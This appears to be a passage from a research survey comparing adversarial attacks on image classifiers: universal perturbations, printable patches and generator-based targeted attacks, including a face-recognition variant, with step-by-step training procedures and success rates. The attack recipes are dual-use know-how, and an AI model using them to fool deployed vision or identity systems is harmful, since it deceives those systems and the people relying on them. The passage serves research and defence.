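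The objective includes no labels and no decision boundary, but with the same 64 photographs, Khrulkov and Oseledets obtained fooling rates of 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. With 16 photographs they still reached 56% on VGG-19. Early layers gave the best results, and the patterns resembled edges. The VGG-19 pattern also fooled VGG-16 on 60% of photographs, more than VGG-16's own pattern did. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that most networks learn to detect edges, so edge-like noise disturbs all of them.

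Within a network, however, the size of the stretch is a poor predictor of the fooling rate. One layer of VGG-19 had a singular value of 3,064 and gave a fooling rate of 52%, while an earlier layer with a value of 785 gave 60%. A large change in a layer's output fools the model only if later layers turn it into a different label.

Zhang and colleagues examine how the network responds to the perturbation itself. They run VGG-19 on the photograph alone, the perturbation alone, and their sum, and record all 1,000 logits each time. They then correlate the logits for the sum with the logits for each part. The part with the higher correlation contributes more to the network's output. They first checked this measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 pairs, VGG-19 gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those pairs, that photograph had the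 higher correlation.

When a universal perturbation targeting "sea lion" was added to a photograph, the network's logits for the sum correlated strongly with its logits for the perturbation alone, and their correlation with the logits for the photograph was close to zero. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated, but less strongly. A tailored perturbation gave the opposite result. It acted like noise by itself and fooled the network only when combined with its photograph. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal perturbation contains features of its own, and that the photograph acts as noise on top of them.

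Zhang and colleagues found that it hardly mattered which of four photograph collections they used to train targeted perturbations. On GoogLeNet, the targeted success rate, averaged over eight target classes, was 59.9% with ImageNet, 59.8% with the everyday scenes of MS-COCO, 58.9% with Pascal VOC and 60.0% with Places365, a collection of places. These similar rates fit the idea that photographs act only as noise, but white images and random noise gave worse results, so natural photographs must contribute something that plain noise lacks.

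These three explanations are mostly compatible. The normal to the boundary between two classes is the gradient of the difference between their logits, which equals the transposed Jacobian of the logits multiplied by a fixed vector. If the Jacobians at many photographs stretch the same few directions most, these normals will also lie mostly along those directions. The low-dimensional subspace and the singular vectors are then probably two descriptions of the same property.

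A pattern can fool a network by disrupting its features or by supplying those of another class. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that their patterns ruin the network's handling of edges and so leave it unsure. In one of their examples, VGG-19 labelled a photograph "mashed potato" with 68.3% confidence before the attack and "flatworm" with only 26.5% after it. This account seems harder to reconcile with that of Zhang and colleagues, but Khrulkov and Oseledets's patterns were not aimed at any class, whereas the clearest results of Zhang and colleagues are for a chosen class.

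Researchers disagree about whether curvature is needed to explain universal perturbations. Jetley and colleagues hold that these perturbations behave like class features because they exploit directions in which the decision boundary curves sharply. Zhang and colleagues, who cite that work, say that the perturbation contains such features regardless of the photograph, and that their explanation doesn't need curvature. Their correlation test doesn't measure curvature, so it can't show which view is right.

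### One chosen class for every image

For targeted universal perturbations, Zhang and colleagues also changed the loss. They raised the target logit on each photograph only until it exceeded the highest other logit by a set margin, so that photographs already classified as the target didn't use up more of the perturbation budget. The change made little difference. Compared with maximising the target logit, it raised the targeted success rate for "sea lion" from 79.0% to 82.8% on VGG-16 but lowered it from 73.1% to 72.3% on VGG-19.

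Yang and colleagues use these "sea lion" perturbations, with a budget of 10, as a baseline. For each one, they report how often the label changed at all and how often it became "sea lion".

| Perturbation built on | Tested on | Any change of label | "Sea lion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-16 | 93.62% | 82.90% |
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 82.99% | 13.69% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 36.03% | 0.01% |
| VGG-19 | VGG-16 | 83.40% | 44.53% |
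| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 55.05% | 1.63% |

On VGG-16 itself, nearly nine in ten of the changed labels became "sea lion". On VGG-19, a close relative, the perturbation changed almost as many labels, but only about one in six of them became "sea lion". On ResNet-152 it still changed more than a third of the labels, but only about five of 50,000 photographs were relabeled "sea lion".

Part of the gap follows from the definitions, since almost every photograph that becomes a "sea lion" also counts as a changed label. An untargeted attack can also settle on whichever labels are easiest to reach, and the dominant labels show that it does. A targeted attack has to move pandas, teapots and viaducts to the same class, however far away that class is for some of them. On their undefended street-scene network, Mummadi and colleagues found that an untargeted universal perturbation needed a budget of 8.5,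 while one aimed at a chosen scene needed 19.9.

To work on an unfamiliar victim, the pattern, like a tailored attack, also needs features that the victim associates with the target class. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* that universal perturbations rely on one network's impression of a class, which doesn't fully represent real images of that class. Zhang and colleagues' correlation measure is consistent with this. For the "sea lion" perturbations, it was 0.48 from VGG-16 to VGG-19 and −0.11 from VGG-16 to ResNet-152.

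### The adversarial patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made models predict a chosen class on most images by allowing the change to be visible. Their attack replaces a small part of the picture with a patch whose pixels the attacker can set to any values. The patch's area limits the change in place of the budget ε.

The attacker trains the patch p to maximise

mean over x, l and t of log Pr( c | A(p, x, l, t) )

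where A rotates and rescales the patch according to t and pastes it into photograph x at location l. In each training step the attacker draws new photographs, locations, angles and sizes. The finished patch therefore has to work on any background and in any position, which also allows an attacker to print it and place it in a real scene.

Brown and colleagues trained a "toaster" patch on five ImageNet networks together and tested it on the same five. In a black-box version, they trained on four and tested on the fifth. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random places in 400 test photographs. The patches were far more effective than a picture of a real toaster pasted in the same way.

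Brown and colleagues explain the patch's effect by how ImageNet classifiers learn. A photograph may show several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so the network learns to pick out the most conspicuous object. The patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. This fits the view that a universal perturbation works by supplying dominant features. Based on their explanation, they predicted that a network that labels each object separately would label the patch a toaster and still label everything else correctly.

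Brown and colleagues compare the patch with an untargeted attack, tailored to each image, that fooled a classifier on most CIFAR-10 images by changing one pixel out of 1,024, or 0.1% of the picture. A reliable patch has to cover a much larger share because it must produce a chosen class on every photograph and from every position, on networks the attacker may not have access to. The attacker can make the patch less suspicious by keeping it close to an existing design during training. A version that looked like a tie-dyed peace sign kept much of its effect.

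## How does a trained generator attack new images when it has one target class?

A perturbation generator can fit the perturbation to each image, unlike a universal perturbation, which is the same for every image. The attacker still does all the training beforehand. Each attack below trains one generator for one target class. The attacks differ mainly in the output the attacker wants from the surrogate model.

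### The training loop

Poursaeed and colleagues set out the basic procedure with their attack, GAP. To train a generator for the target class "dog", the attacker repeats five steps:

1. The attacker runs the generator on a batch of photographs and gets one pattern for each.
2. The attacker multiplies each pattern by min(1, ε / ‖G(x)‖∞), which shrinks any pattern that exceeds the budget.
3. The attacker adds each pattern to its photograph and clips the pixel values to the valid range.
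4. The surrogate, whose weights stay fixed, classifies the results.
5. The attacker computes the loss for "dog", passes its gradient back through the surrogate to the generator, and updates only the generator's weights.

A tailored attack uses the gradient to update the pixels of one perturbation. Training a generator carries the gradient one stage further back, to update weights that are used for every image. Attacking a new image then takes only the first three steps, with a single run of the generator. Poursaeed and colleagues measured 0.28 milliseconds per image on Inception-v3, at a time when a strong iterative attack could take several minutes.

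Attackers enforce the budget in different ways. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) adds a term to the loss that favours small perturbations. GAP has no such term, because the scaling in step 2 keeps every perturbation within the budget. In several later attacks, the generator outputs a whole altered image, and the attacker clips it so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε.

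GAP's targeted loss is the logarithm of the cross-entropy, log(−log p), where p is the surrogate's probability for the target class. For a single image, its derivative with respect to the target logit is −(1 − p) / (−log p), which is about −0.72 when p is 0.5 and −0.995 when p is 0.99. At p = 0.99, the derivative of plain cross-entropy is only −0.01. The logarithm therefore largely prevents the fading gradient that weakens tailored attacks that use cross-entropy.

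GAP can produce both universal and image-dependent perturbations, so its results show fairly directly how much the success rate drops when an attack uses one fixed pattern for every image. Poursaeed and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 in the white-box setting with a perturbation budget of 10. Universal perturbations had an average success rate of 52.0% over ten randomly chosen target classes, while image-dependent perturbations averaged 89.1%, also over ten random classes. For the target "teapot", the rates were 62.2% and 90.6%.

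### CD-AP and training on unrelated pictures

GAP's targeted tests on ImageNet were on the surrogate itself. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, introduced CD-AP to make generators transfer better. Its main change is a "relativistic" loss, which compares the surrogate's output for the perturbed photograph with its output for the clean one. For an untargeted attack, the attacker trains the generator to raise

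−log [ exp(a′_y − a_y) / Σ exp(a′_k − a_k) ]

where a and a′ are the logits for the clean and perturbed photographs, y is the photograph's own class, and the sum runs over all classes k. Plain cross-entropy has the same form without the clean logits.

The subtraction matters most when the surrogate classifies the clean photograph with near certainty, because it keeps the training signal strong. Suppose the surrogate gives the clean panda photograph a probability of 0.99 for "panda", and the generator does not yet change any logit. The derivative of plain cross-entropy with respect to the panda logit is 0.99 − 1, or −0.01. In the relativistic loss, all 1,000 differences are zero, so the fraction in brackets is 1/1,000 and the derivative is −0.999.

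Naseer, Khan and colleagues trained generators on paintings, comics and chest X-rays as well as on ImageNet to find out whether the training images mattered. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, the generator trained on paintings fooled Inception-v4 on 99.7% of test photographs, and the one trained on ImageNet fooled it on 99.1%. The training images mattered more for other pairs of models. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, VGG-16 as the target and a budget of 10, the rates were 87.0% for paintings and 95.4% for ImageNet.

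Naseer, Khan and colleagues credit the relativistic loss for this transfer between kinds of picture, but their comparison suggests that it contributes only modestly. A generator trained on paintings against ResNet-152, with plain cross-entropy instead, still fooled VGG-16 on 79.2% of photographs.

These generators were also trained with an ImageNet classifier as the surrogate, so the attacker had some knowledge of ImageNet. A stricter test used ChexNet, a network trained to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays, as the surrogate. With a budget of 16, the generator trained on comics fooled ResNet-50 on 51.8% of photographs and the one trained on X-rays fooled it on 34.5%, compared with 25.8% for random noise. Some of the effect carries over between unrelated tasks, but far less than with the ImageNet surrogate, where rates were near 99%.

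All of these results are for untargeted attacks. For a chosen target class, the printed loss is the cross-entropy of the perturbed photograph with that class, plus the cross-entropy of the clean photograph with its true class. The generator can't affect the second term, because the surrogate's weights are fixed and the clean photograph doesn't pass through the generator. The printed loss therefore trains the generator in the same way as plain cross-entropy with the target class.

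### TTP and the distribution of the target class

*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer et al., 2021) argues that GAP and CD-AP both depend too heavily on one surrogate's class boundaries. Its attack, TTP, uses real photographs of the target class as a guide. In each training step, the attacker draws a batch of ordinary photographs and a batch from the target class, such as dogs. The attacker also makes a copy of each ordinary photograph and rotates, crops, flips or recolours it. The generator perturbs the ordinary photographs and the copies, and the surrogate processes both sets and the unperturbed dog photographs.

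The first part of the loss compares the surrogate's output for a perturbed photograph, P, with its output for a dog photograph, Q, after a softmax has turned both into probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P), where KL(P‖Q) = Σ P_k log(P_k / Q_k)

This sum is zero only when the two outputs agree on every class. Suppose there are three classes, and the surrogate gives a real dog photograph probabilities of 0.90 for "dog", 0.09 for "wolf" and 0.01 for "panda". A perturbed panda photograph with probabilities of 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09 has the same cross-entropy for "dog", but its TTP loss is about 0.35 because the surrogate still gives "panda" a higher probability than "wolf". To lower that loss, the generator has to match the dog photograph's probabilities for all the classes, including those that real dogs partly resemble.

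The second part applies the same formula to the altered copies, so the pattern also works when the picture underneath changes. For the third part, the attacker computes the cosine similarity between the surrogate's outputs for every pair of dog photographs in the batch, and then between its outputs for each perturbed photograph and each perturbed copy. The attacker turns every row of similarities into probabilities and penalises the differences between the two tables. This encourages the perturbed pictures to resemble one another about as closely as real dog photographs do. The total loss is the unweighted sum of the three parts.

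This loss uses no class labels, so the surrogate doesn't need a "dog" class or even a classification layer. Naseer and colleagues also used MoCo, a network trained on unlabelled photographs, and obtained better targeted transfer than GAP and CD-AP did with a labelled surrogate. But the attacker must know which photographs show the target. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) describes these as images whose true label is the target class, and TTP used 1,300 per class. When the surrogate is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the outputs that TTP matches are its 1,000 class scores, so class boundaries still influence the result.

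Naseer and colleagues' best-known figure is a targeted success rate of 32.63% from VGG19-BN, a version of VGG-19 with normalised layers, to WideResNet-50-2, a deeper and more accurate network. They describe this as four times the rate of the best earlier generator and 16 times that of the best tailored attack they tested. The table compares this result with the same tests from ResNet-50. All rates are averages over ten target classes at a budget of 16.

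| Attack | VGG19-BN to WideResNet | ResNet-50 to WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| MIM (tailored) | 0.47% | 3.17% |
| Po-TRIP (tailored) | 2.01% | 15.10% |
| GAP | 7.78% | 61.82% |
| CD-AP | 8.35% | 69.27% |
| TTP, trained on paintings | 31.00% | 75.92% |
| TTP | 32.63% | 78.25% |
| TTP, four surrogates of the same family | 48.03% | 92.63% |

The fourfold gain was measured with a surrogate on which the older generators did poorly. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate instead, TTP leads CD-AP by nine percentage points. The comparison also leaves out the Logit attack, a tailored attack that runs for 300 rounds, so the sixteenfold gain is weak evidence of how TTP compares with the best tailored attacks.

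Altered copies account for much of TTP's success. They raised the average success rate from 63.5% to 78.8% when attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-16. The gain varied widely by target class, with the rate rising from 43.9% to 94.9% for "hippopotamus" but only from 56.5% to 56.7% for "grey owl". Using several surrogates also helps because related networks rely on different evidence. For "snowmobile", a generator trained on DenseNet-121 drew mostly the vehicle's blades, whereas one trained on DenseNet-169 emphasised the pine trees behind it.

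Other attacks soon outperformed TTP. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) reports that its attack, DRA, beat TTP by a large margin. DRA modifies the surrogate before computing perturbations. In 2024, Peng and colleagues called another generator, M3D, the state of the art. M3D trains a surrogate and a copy of it to produce different outputs, while training the generator to fool both.

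### TTAA: labels and features together

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples*, argue that an attacker needs information about the target class from both the surrogate's final output and the features in a middle layer. The final output shows which class a picture belongs to, but matching it alone can leave much of the original object's content in place. Middle-layer features transfer better between networks but respond only weakly to the target label.

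Their attack, TTAA, therefore has two losses. The label loss is the same two-way KL comparison as in TTP. For the feature loss, a second network, the discriminator, takes middle-layer features and estimates the probability D that they came from a real picture of the target class. The generator's feature loss is −log D, which falls as D rises. The discriminator is trained during the attack's training, as in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The code that wanggroupAI released trains both networks.

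While training the generator, TTAA also erases random squares of each perturbation, which discourages the generator from concentrating the useful part of the pattern in one region of the image. The perturbation has to work during training even when parts of it are missing, much as the tailored Everywhere attack makes each block work almost alone. The attacker uses the whole perturbation at attack time.

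Wang, Yang and colleagues report that TTAA reaches a targeted success rate of 95.13% when transferred from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121. TTP's 32.63% is for a different victim model, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure how much TTAA improved on TTP.

### DGTA-PI and the two-way division

GAP, CD-AP and TTP apply the same network weights to every photograph. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Generative Targeted Attacks with Pattern Injection*, suspected that this limits a generator. In their attack, DGTA-PI, some weights depend on the photograph. A convolutional layer normally slides one fixed set of weights, W, across the picture. DGTA-PI uses

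W + ΔW, with ΔW = α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + … + α_N W_N

The attacker learns W and all the W_n during training. For each new photograph, an attention mechanism sets the mixing weights α by comparing the photograph's features with learned queries, so the panda and the teapot pass through slightly different networks.

The generator also carries a stored summary of the target class, made up of a scale γ and a shift β. During training, the attacker extracts these from photographs of the target class and keeps a running average. Inside the generator, each layer's features X, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, become

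γ · (X − μ) / σ + β

This step replaces some of the photograph's statistics with the target's. Feng and colleagues support it with a proof for a simple classifier that separates two Gaussian distributions, where the best perturbation contains a term that rescales the input to the target's mean and spread. That is a reasonable motivation, but a deep network has far more complicated boundaries. The training loss is the same three-part sum as in TTP.

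Feng and colleagues tested four single-target generators on 1,000 photographs with a budget of 16 and eight target classes. The following results are the generators' rates averaged over the six victims that weren't the surrogate.

| Surrogate | GAP | CD-AP | TTP | DGTA-PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 35.1% | 40.7% | 60.1% | 65.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 36.2% | 45.1% | 31.1% | 52.8% |
| VGG-16 | 4.8% | 7.6% | 22.5% | 25.8% |

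DGTA-PI has the highest average in every row, but TTP falls behind both older generators when the surrogate is Inception-v3. TTP led throughout Naseer and colleagues' main tests, which used surrogates from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families. Matching the target distribution is therefore not reliably better than cross-entropy. It is also unclear how much the photograph-dependent weights contribute to DGTA-PI's lead. Feng and colleagues tested two to eight extra weight sets and found no further gain above four, but they did not include a generator with no extra sets in that comparison.

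Feng and colleagues present DGTA-PI as the first attack to bridge instance-specific and instance-agnostic attacks. If "instance-specific" means that the pattern varies with the photograph, GAP's image-dependent version had already done this. If it means that learning happens after the photograph arrives, DGTA-PI doesn't qualify, because the attacker has fixed W, every W_n and the attention mechanism by then. The generator computes α during its single run, without a surrogate, gradient or search. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) accordingly lists DGTA-PI among the instance-agnostic attacks.

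That classification seems right. The adaptive weights make G a more flexible function of the photograph, but the attacker still learns that single function in advance. A real hybrid would start from the generator's output, then refine it for the particular photograph by following a classifier's gradients.

### One network for each class

All five attacks need a separate network for each target class, so covering ImageNet's 1,000 classes means training 1,000 networks. Changing the surrogate model requires retraining all of them.

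Training TTP for one class takes 20 passes over 50,000 photographs and their altered copies, or two million generator runs. Training it for 1,000 classes would take two billion. Naseer and colleagues' largest test covered 100 classes. In *Any Target Can be Offense*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues wanted to compare TTP with their own attack on 200 classes, but they judged 200 trainings too demanding and trained TTP for ten classes per surrogate instead. An attacker can avoid a separate training for each class only by making the target class an input to the generator.

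## How can one generator aim at many target classes?

A multi-target generator takes the target class as a second input, alongside the photograph. Early methods supply a class label, which is only a position in a list. Later ones supply a phrase that names the class, or a photograph of an example. The form of this input matters most when the attacker targets a class that was not used in training. The generator has not learned what a new label refers to, but a new phrase or picture may resemble ones it was trained on.

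### A class label

MAN consists mainly of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the photograph into feature maps, grids of numbers that show where certain patterns appear in the picture. The decoder turns feature maps into an altered photograph. The target label enters between the two as a one-hot vector, a list with one number per class that is 1 for the target and 0 for every other class.

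Han and colleagues tried two ways of combining the label with the feature maps. The first copies the one-hot vector to every position in the grid and stacks the copies on the feature maps as extra layers. The second uses a small network to turn the label into a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature map, then multiplies each map by its weight, so the labels "dog" and "viaduct" suppress different maps. Neither version was better in every test. In single-target tests on ImageNet, where the label stayed fixed during training, the first transferred better from VGG-16 to VGG-19 (85.8% against 71.8%), while the second transferred better from ResNet-152 to ResNet-101 (77.6% against 52.8%).

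MAN covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes with one network. According to Yang and colleagues, Han and colleagues themselves acknowledged that so many classes made transfer difficult. Yang and colleagues designed their own attack, C-GSP, to transfer better. Its generator computes a perturbation in five steps:

1. A mapping network, made up of a few fully connected layers and a normalisation layer, turns the one-hot label into a vector w.
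2. The encoder turns the photograph into feature maps.
3. The generator copies w to every position in the grid and stacks the copies on the feature maps.
4. The remaining layers turn the stack into a grid f, the same size as the photograph.
5. The perturbation is δ = ε · tanh(f).

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the perturbation can't exceed the budget. CD-AP clips its output instead. Once a pixel value has passed the limit, clipping sets its gradient to zero, so that pixel doesn't contribute to the generator's training in that round. With tanh, the gradient shrinks but never disappears. At a budget of 16, f = 1 gives a change of 12.2, and the gradient is 42% of its maximum. At f = 3, the change is 15.9, and about 1% of the gradient remains.

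C-GSP also blurs each perturbation slightly, both during training and when attacking. This seems to help against adversarially trained victims, which are networks trained on adversarial examples to make them more resistant. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, C-GSP had an average targeted success rate of 36.4% on three such victims, compared with 5.1% for CD-AP, whose perturbations Yang and colleagues blurred only after training. The two attacks differ in other ways, so the blurring may not explain the whole gap.

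The choice of generator network also mattered. Yang and colleagues tried BigGAN, which was designed to create pictures from random numbers, and it performed very poorly even on the surrogate.

### Dividing 1,000 classes into groups

Yang and colleagues found that one generator became less effective as they added target classes, so they divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes among 20 generators. They wanted each generator's 50 classes to be as different from each other as possible.

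To measure how alike two classes are, they use the surrogate's last layer. This layer has a vector of weights for each class, which roughly marks the centre of that class's features. A kernel function turns the distance between two of these vectors into a similarity L_ij, which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones. A determinantal point process then draws a group S at random, with probability proportional to det(L_S), the determinant of the table of similarities within the group. For a group of two classes with similarity s, the determinant is

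1 · 1 − s · s = 1 − s²

If two breeds of dog have a similarity of 0.9, their determinant is 0.19. If a dog and a viaduct have a similarity of 0.1, their determinant is 0.99, so the process is about five times as likely to draw the dog and the viaduct together as the two breeds. Yang and colleagues use a version called a k-DPP, which fixes the group size at k. The algorithm draws the classes one at a time, and each draw makes similar classes less likely to follow. Repeating the procedure produces all 20 groups. If each group comes only from the classes not yet assigned, the last group is whatever remains, so it may be less varied than the others.

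In one comparison, a generator trained on similar classes reached a worse training loss and transferred less well than one trained on varied classes. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the classes influencing one another. One possible reason is that the patterns for two breeds of dog must differ in fine details, and different networks may rely on different details.

In *Any Target Can be Offense*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues use a simpler rule to choose training classes. They start with a random class and repeatedly add the one least similar, on average, to those already chosen. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this raised the success rate on ResNet-152 by 16.5 percentage points compared with choosing classes at random. The two methods select different classes, so part of that gain may come from easier targets.

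The 20 C-GSP generators had an average success rate of 29.1% across six victim models, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and targets drawn at random from all 1,000 classes.

Yang and colleagues also adapted C-GSP to face recognition, where the target is a person. The loss becomes the distance between the surrogate's features for the altered face and its features for a reference photograph of that person. With five target people and ArcFace as the surrogate, 47.9% to 67.8% of the altered faces passed as the target on four other face-recognition networks.

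Gao, Qi and colleagues introduced another label-based attack, ESMA, in 2023. According to Sun and colleagues, it steers images toward regions where examples of the target class are densely packed. If an image has only just crossed the surrogate's boundary for "dog", the victim may still classify it as a panda. Separately trained networks probably agree more in regions where they all had many training examples of dogs.

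### A phrase that names the class

A one-hot vector contains no information about what a class looks like, so the generator has to learn that entirely from the surrogate's responses. Fang and colleagues argue that this limits how well label-based attacks transfer, and their attack, CGNC, uses a text description instead. The attacker puts the class name into the phrase "a photo of a {class}" and runs the phrase through CLIP's text encoder. CLIP's training on pictures and their captions gives related phrases similar vectors, so the resulting vector already contains some information about how the class looks.

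The text enters the generator in two places. First, a few layers shrink CLIP's 512 numbers to 16, and the encoder stacks these 16 numbers on its feature maps several times as it reduces the photograph's resolution. Second, the decoder receives the full text vector e through cross-attention:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here Q comes from the decoder's image features z, while K and V come from e, each through a learned matrix, and d is a scaling constant. Cross-attention generally lets each position in the image draw on different parts of a text. But the dimensions that Fang and colleagues give imply only one text vector per image. The softmax for each position would then have a single entry, which always equals 1, so every position would receive the same transformed text vector. The text would still influence the decoder, but different parts of the image could not draw on different words.

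The rest of the attack is close to C-GSP. The loss is the cross-entropy for the target class, and ε · tanh bounds the output. During training, the generator also perturbs an altered copy of each photograph.

Fang and colleagues report that CGNC gains 21.46 percentage points over C-GSP for attacks from ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121, but the comparison appears to involve two different victims. The 85.66% that Chen and colleagues list for CGNC is for DenseNet-121, while the 64.20% listed for C-GSP matches a score that Yang and colleagues report for DenseNet-201. Without the DenseNet column, CGNC averages 53.0% over the five remaining victims with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, and C-GSP averages 43.6%. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, CGNC averages 50.8% and C-GSP 52.0%. Text therefore helps with one surrogate but not the other, at least with only eight target classes.

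Fang and colleagues can also turn the trained generator into a single-target one by fixing the phrase, for example at "a photo of a sea lion", and continuing training. Plain fine-tuning helped little with some classes and lowered the success rate for others, partly because the generator sometimes concentrated the perturbation in one part of the picture. They therefore erase random squares of the perturbation during fine-tuning, as the single-target attack TTAA does. Chen and colleagues also list results for this version, which has an average success rate of 70.0% over six victim models with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The attacker still needs a separate network for each class fine-tuned this way, but each one starts from the trained multi-target generator.

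### Dual-Flow and the path through a diffusion model

Dual-Flow, by Chen and colleagues, also receives the target as a phrase, but it replaces the usual generator with a diffusion model, which creates a picture by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. At each time t, a network computes a velocity, the direction in which the picture should change next. Time runs from 0 (a clean picture) to 1 (pure noise). An attacker can also follow the velocity in the opposite direction to move a photograph towards noise.

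Chen and colleagues use Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. They keep its original velocity function, v, and fine-tune a second version, u, with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. To turn a panda into a dog, the attacker takes these steps:

1. Starting from the photograph at t = 0, the attacker takes six steps towards noise, x ← x + h · v(x, t), without any text. The step size h is about 0.04, so the image stops a quarter of the way to noise.
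2. The attacker takes six steps back, x ← x − h · u(x, t, c), where c stands for the phrase "a photo of a dog".
3. The attacker clips the result so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε.

If u were the same as v and received no text, the second step would approximately recover the original panda. The target class affects the result only through u.

Dual-Flow runs a large network twelve times to attack one image, while C-GSP and CGNC need only one run. None of the twelve runs uses a classifier or its gradients, so Dual-Flow still meets the definition of a shared attack.

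To train u, the attacker takes the same steps, using u in its current state. After each step back, the attacker estimates the finished picture by extrapolating in a straight line to t = 0:

x̂₀ = x_t − t · u(x_t, t, c)

The attacker clips this estimate to the budget, runs the surrogate on it, and uses the cross-entropy for "dog" to update the added weights. Each photograph produces six updates. Pixels whose change exceeds the budget contribute no gradient.

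Diffusion models usually don't need such a path during training, because mixing a clean picture with random noise gives an example for any chosen moment. This doesn't work here because u gradually changes the panda on the way back. By t = 0.1, the image already contains traces of a dog, which a noisy photograph of a panda would not. If u trained only on noisy photographs, it would receive quite different images during an attack. Following the real path in training avoids this mismatch.

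Chen and colleagues also prove that an update at one step does not raise the loss at the next if the steps are small enough and the functions smooth. The proof uses a first-order approximation, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement with only six steps, but their test results are consistent with it. They compared Dual-Flow with two random variants. In one, the attacker adds random noise to the photograph once and follows the path back. In the other, the attacker trains u on photographs with noise added for a randomly chosen moment. For each variant, they tried two standard ways of stepping back, DDIM and DDPM. ResNet-152 was the surrogate, and the last column is an average over six victims.

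| Training | Stepping back | On the surrogate | On the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path in both directions (Dual-Flow) | Deterministic | 92.39% | 70.76% |
| Noise added once, then the path back | DDPM | 74.58% | 46.04% |
| Noise added once, then the path back | DDIM | 68.56% | 40.12% |
| Noise for a random moment | DDIM | 55.39% | 33.00% |
| Noise for a random moment | DDPM | 29.19% | 14.86% |

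The attack drops from 70.76% to 46.04% when random noise replaces the deterministic steps towards noise. This gap doesn't measure the benefit of following the path back, because the better random variant follows it too. The difference between the two random variants is a better measure of that benefit, which is about 7 percentage points with DDIM and 31 with DDPM. Extra steps during the attack also help the variants that follow the path and hurt the one that doesn't, as we would expect from the mismatch.

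In another test, Chen and colleagues added a penalty that kept the result close to the original path. The penalty lowered the average success rate on the victim models from 70.76% to 56.10%. They got better results by letting the image change freely and clipping it afterwards.

With the DenseNet column left out again, Dual-Flow averages 72.2% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 67.8% with ResNet-152, well above both C-GSP and CGNC. Its lead is larger on six victim models trained to resist attacks or changes in image style. The averages there, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, are 62.3% for Dual-Flow, 28.6% for CGNC and 24.3% for C-GSP.

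Much of this advantage probably comes from Stable Diffusion, which can draw the target classes before the attacker trains anything. Before clipping, Dual-Flow turns the photograph into a picture that keeps its layout and colours but looks much more like the target class. After clipping, the perturbation still contains a faint picture of the target. When Chen and colleagues rescaled the perturbations from the Inception-v3 version and gave them to six victim models without the photographs, the models classified them as the target class 55% to 81% of the time, compared with 3% to 22% for CGNC's perturbations.

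Yang and colleagues had found something similar with C-GSP. When given only the perturbations, without an image, three victim models assigned the target class an average confidence of 0.35 to 0.46 for C-GSP and less than 0.01 for the tailored attack MIM. These results fit Zhang and colleagues' explanation of universal perturbations, in which the perturbation supplies features of the target class and the photograph acts as noise.

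### An example image and classes absent from training

A generator that receives a one-hot label can't aim at a class missing from its training, because the label for that class selects weights in the mapping network that no training example adjusted. Sun and colleagues designed GAKer to remove this limit by giving the generator a photograph of the target. To get the panda classified as a dog, the attacker supplies the panda image and any photograph of a dog.

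GAKer runs the dog photograph through the surrogate without its classification layer and gets a feature vector. Small networks adapt this vector to the size of each block in the generator, which combines it with the panda's features. The generator outputs a whole image x′, and the attacker clips it to the budget. For a target photograph x_t, the loss is

[1 − cos(F(x′), F(x_t))] + 0.5 · [1 − cos(F(x′ − x), F(x_t))]

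Here F is the surrogate without its last layer, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. The first part makes the altered panda resemble the dog photograph in the surrogate's features. The second makes the perturbation by itself resemble the dog photograph. Neither part contains a class label, so the attacker can use the same procedure for any target photograph.

Sun and colleagues trained GAKer on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on both those and the other 800. For each training class, they used the 325 photographs that the classifier labelled most reliably. Adding more photographs slightly lowered the success rate, perhaps because the extra ones were blurred or showed the object partly hidden. With only 10 or 50 training classes, GAKer did poorly on unseen classes. With 500, it reached 49.5% on unseen classes when the surrogate was also the victim, but the team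 used 200 to limit the computation needed for training.

The table gives averages over the seven victim models other than the surrogate. Each of the three attacks used one generator trained on the same 200 classes, four times as many as Yang and colleagues recommend for C-GSP.

| Surrogate | C-GSP, seen classes | ESMA, seen classes | GAKer, seen classes | C-GSP, unseen classes | GAKer, unseen classes |
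|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.6% | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.09% | 12.8% |
| VGG-19 | 15.4% | 16.3% | 16.0% | 0.07% | 5.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 29.8% | 24.5% | 44.9% | 0.04% | 12.5% |

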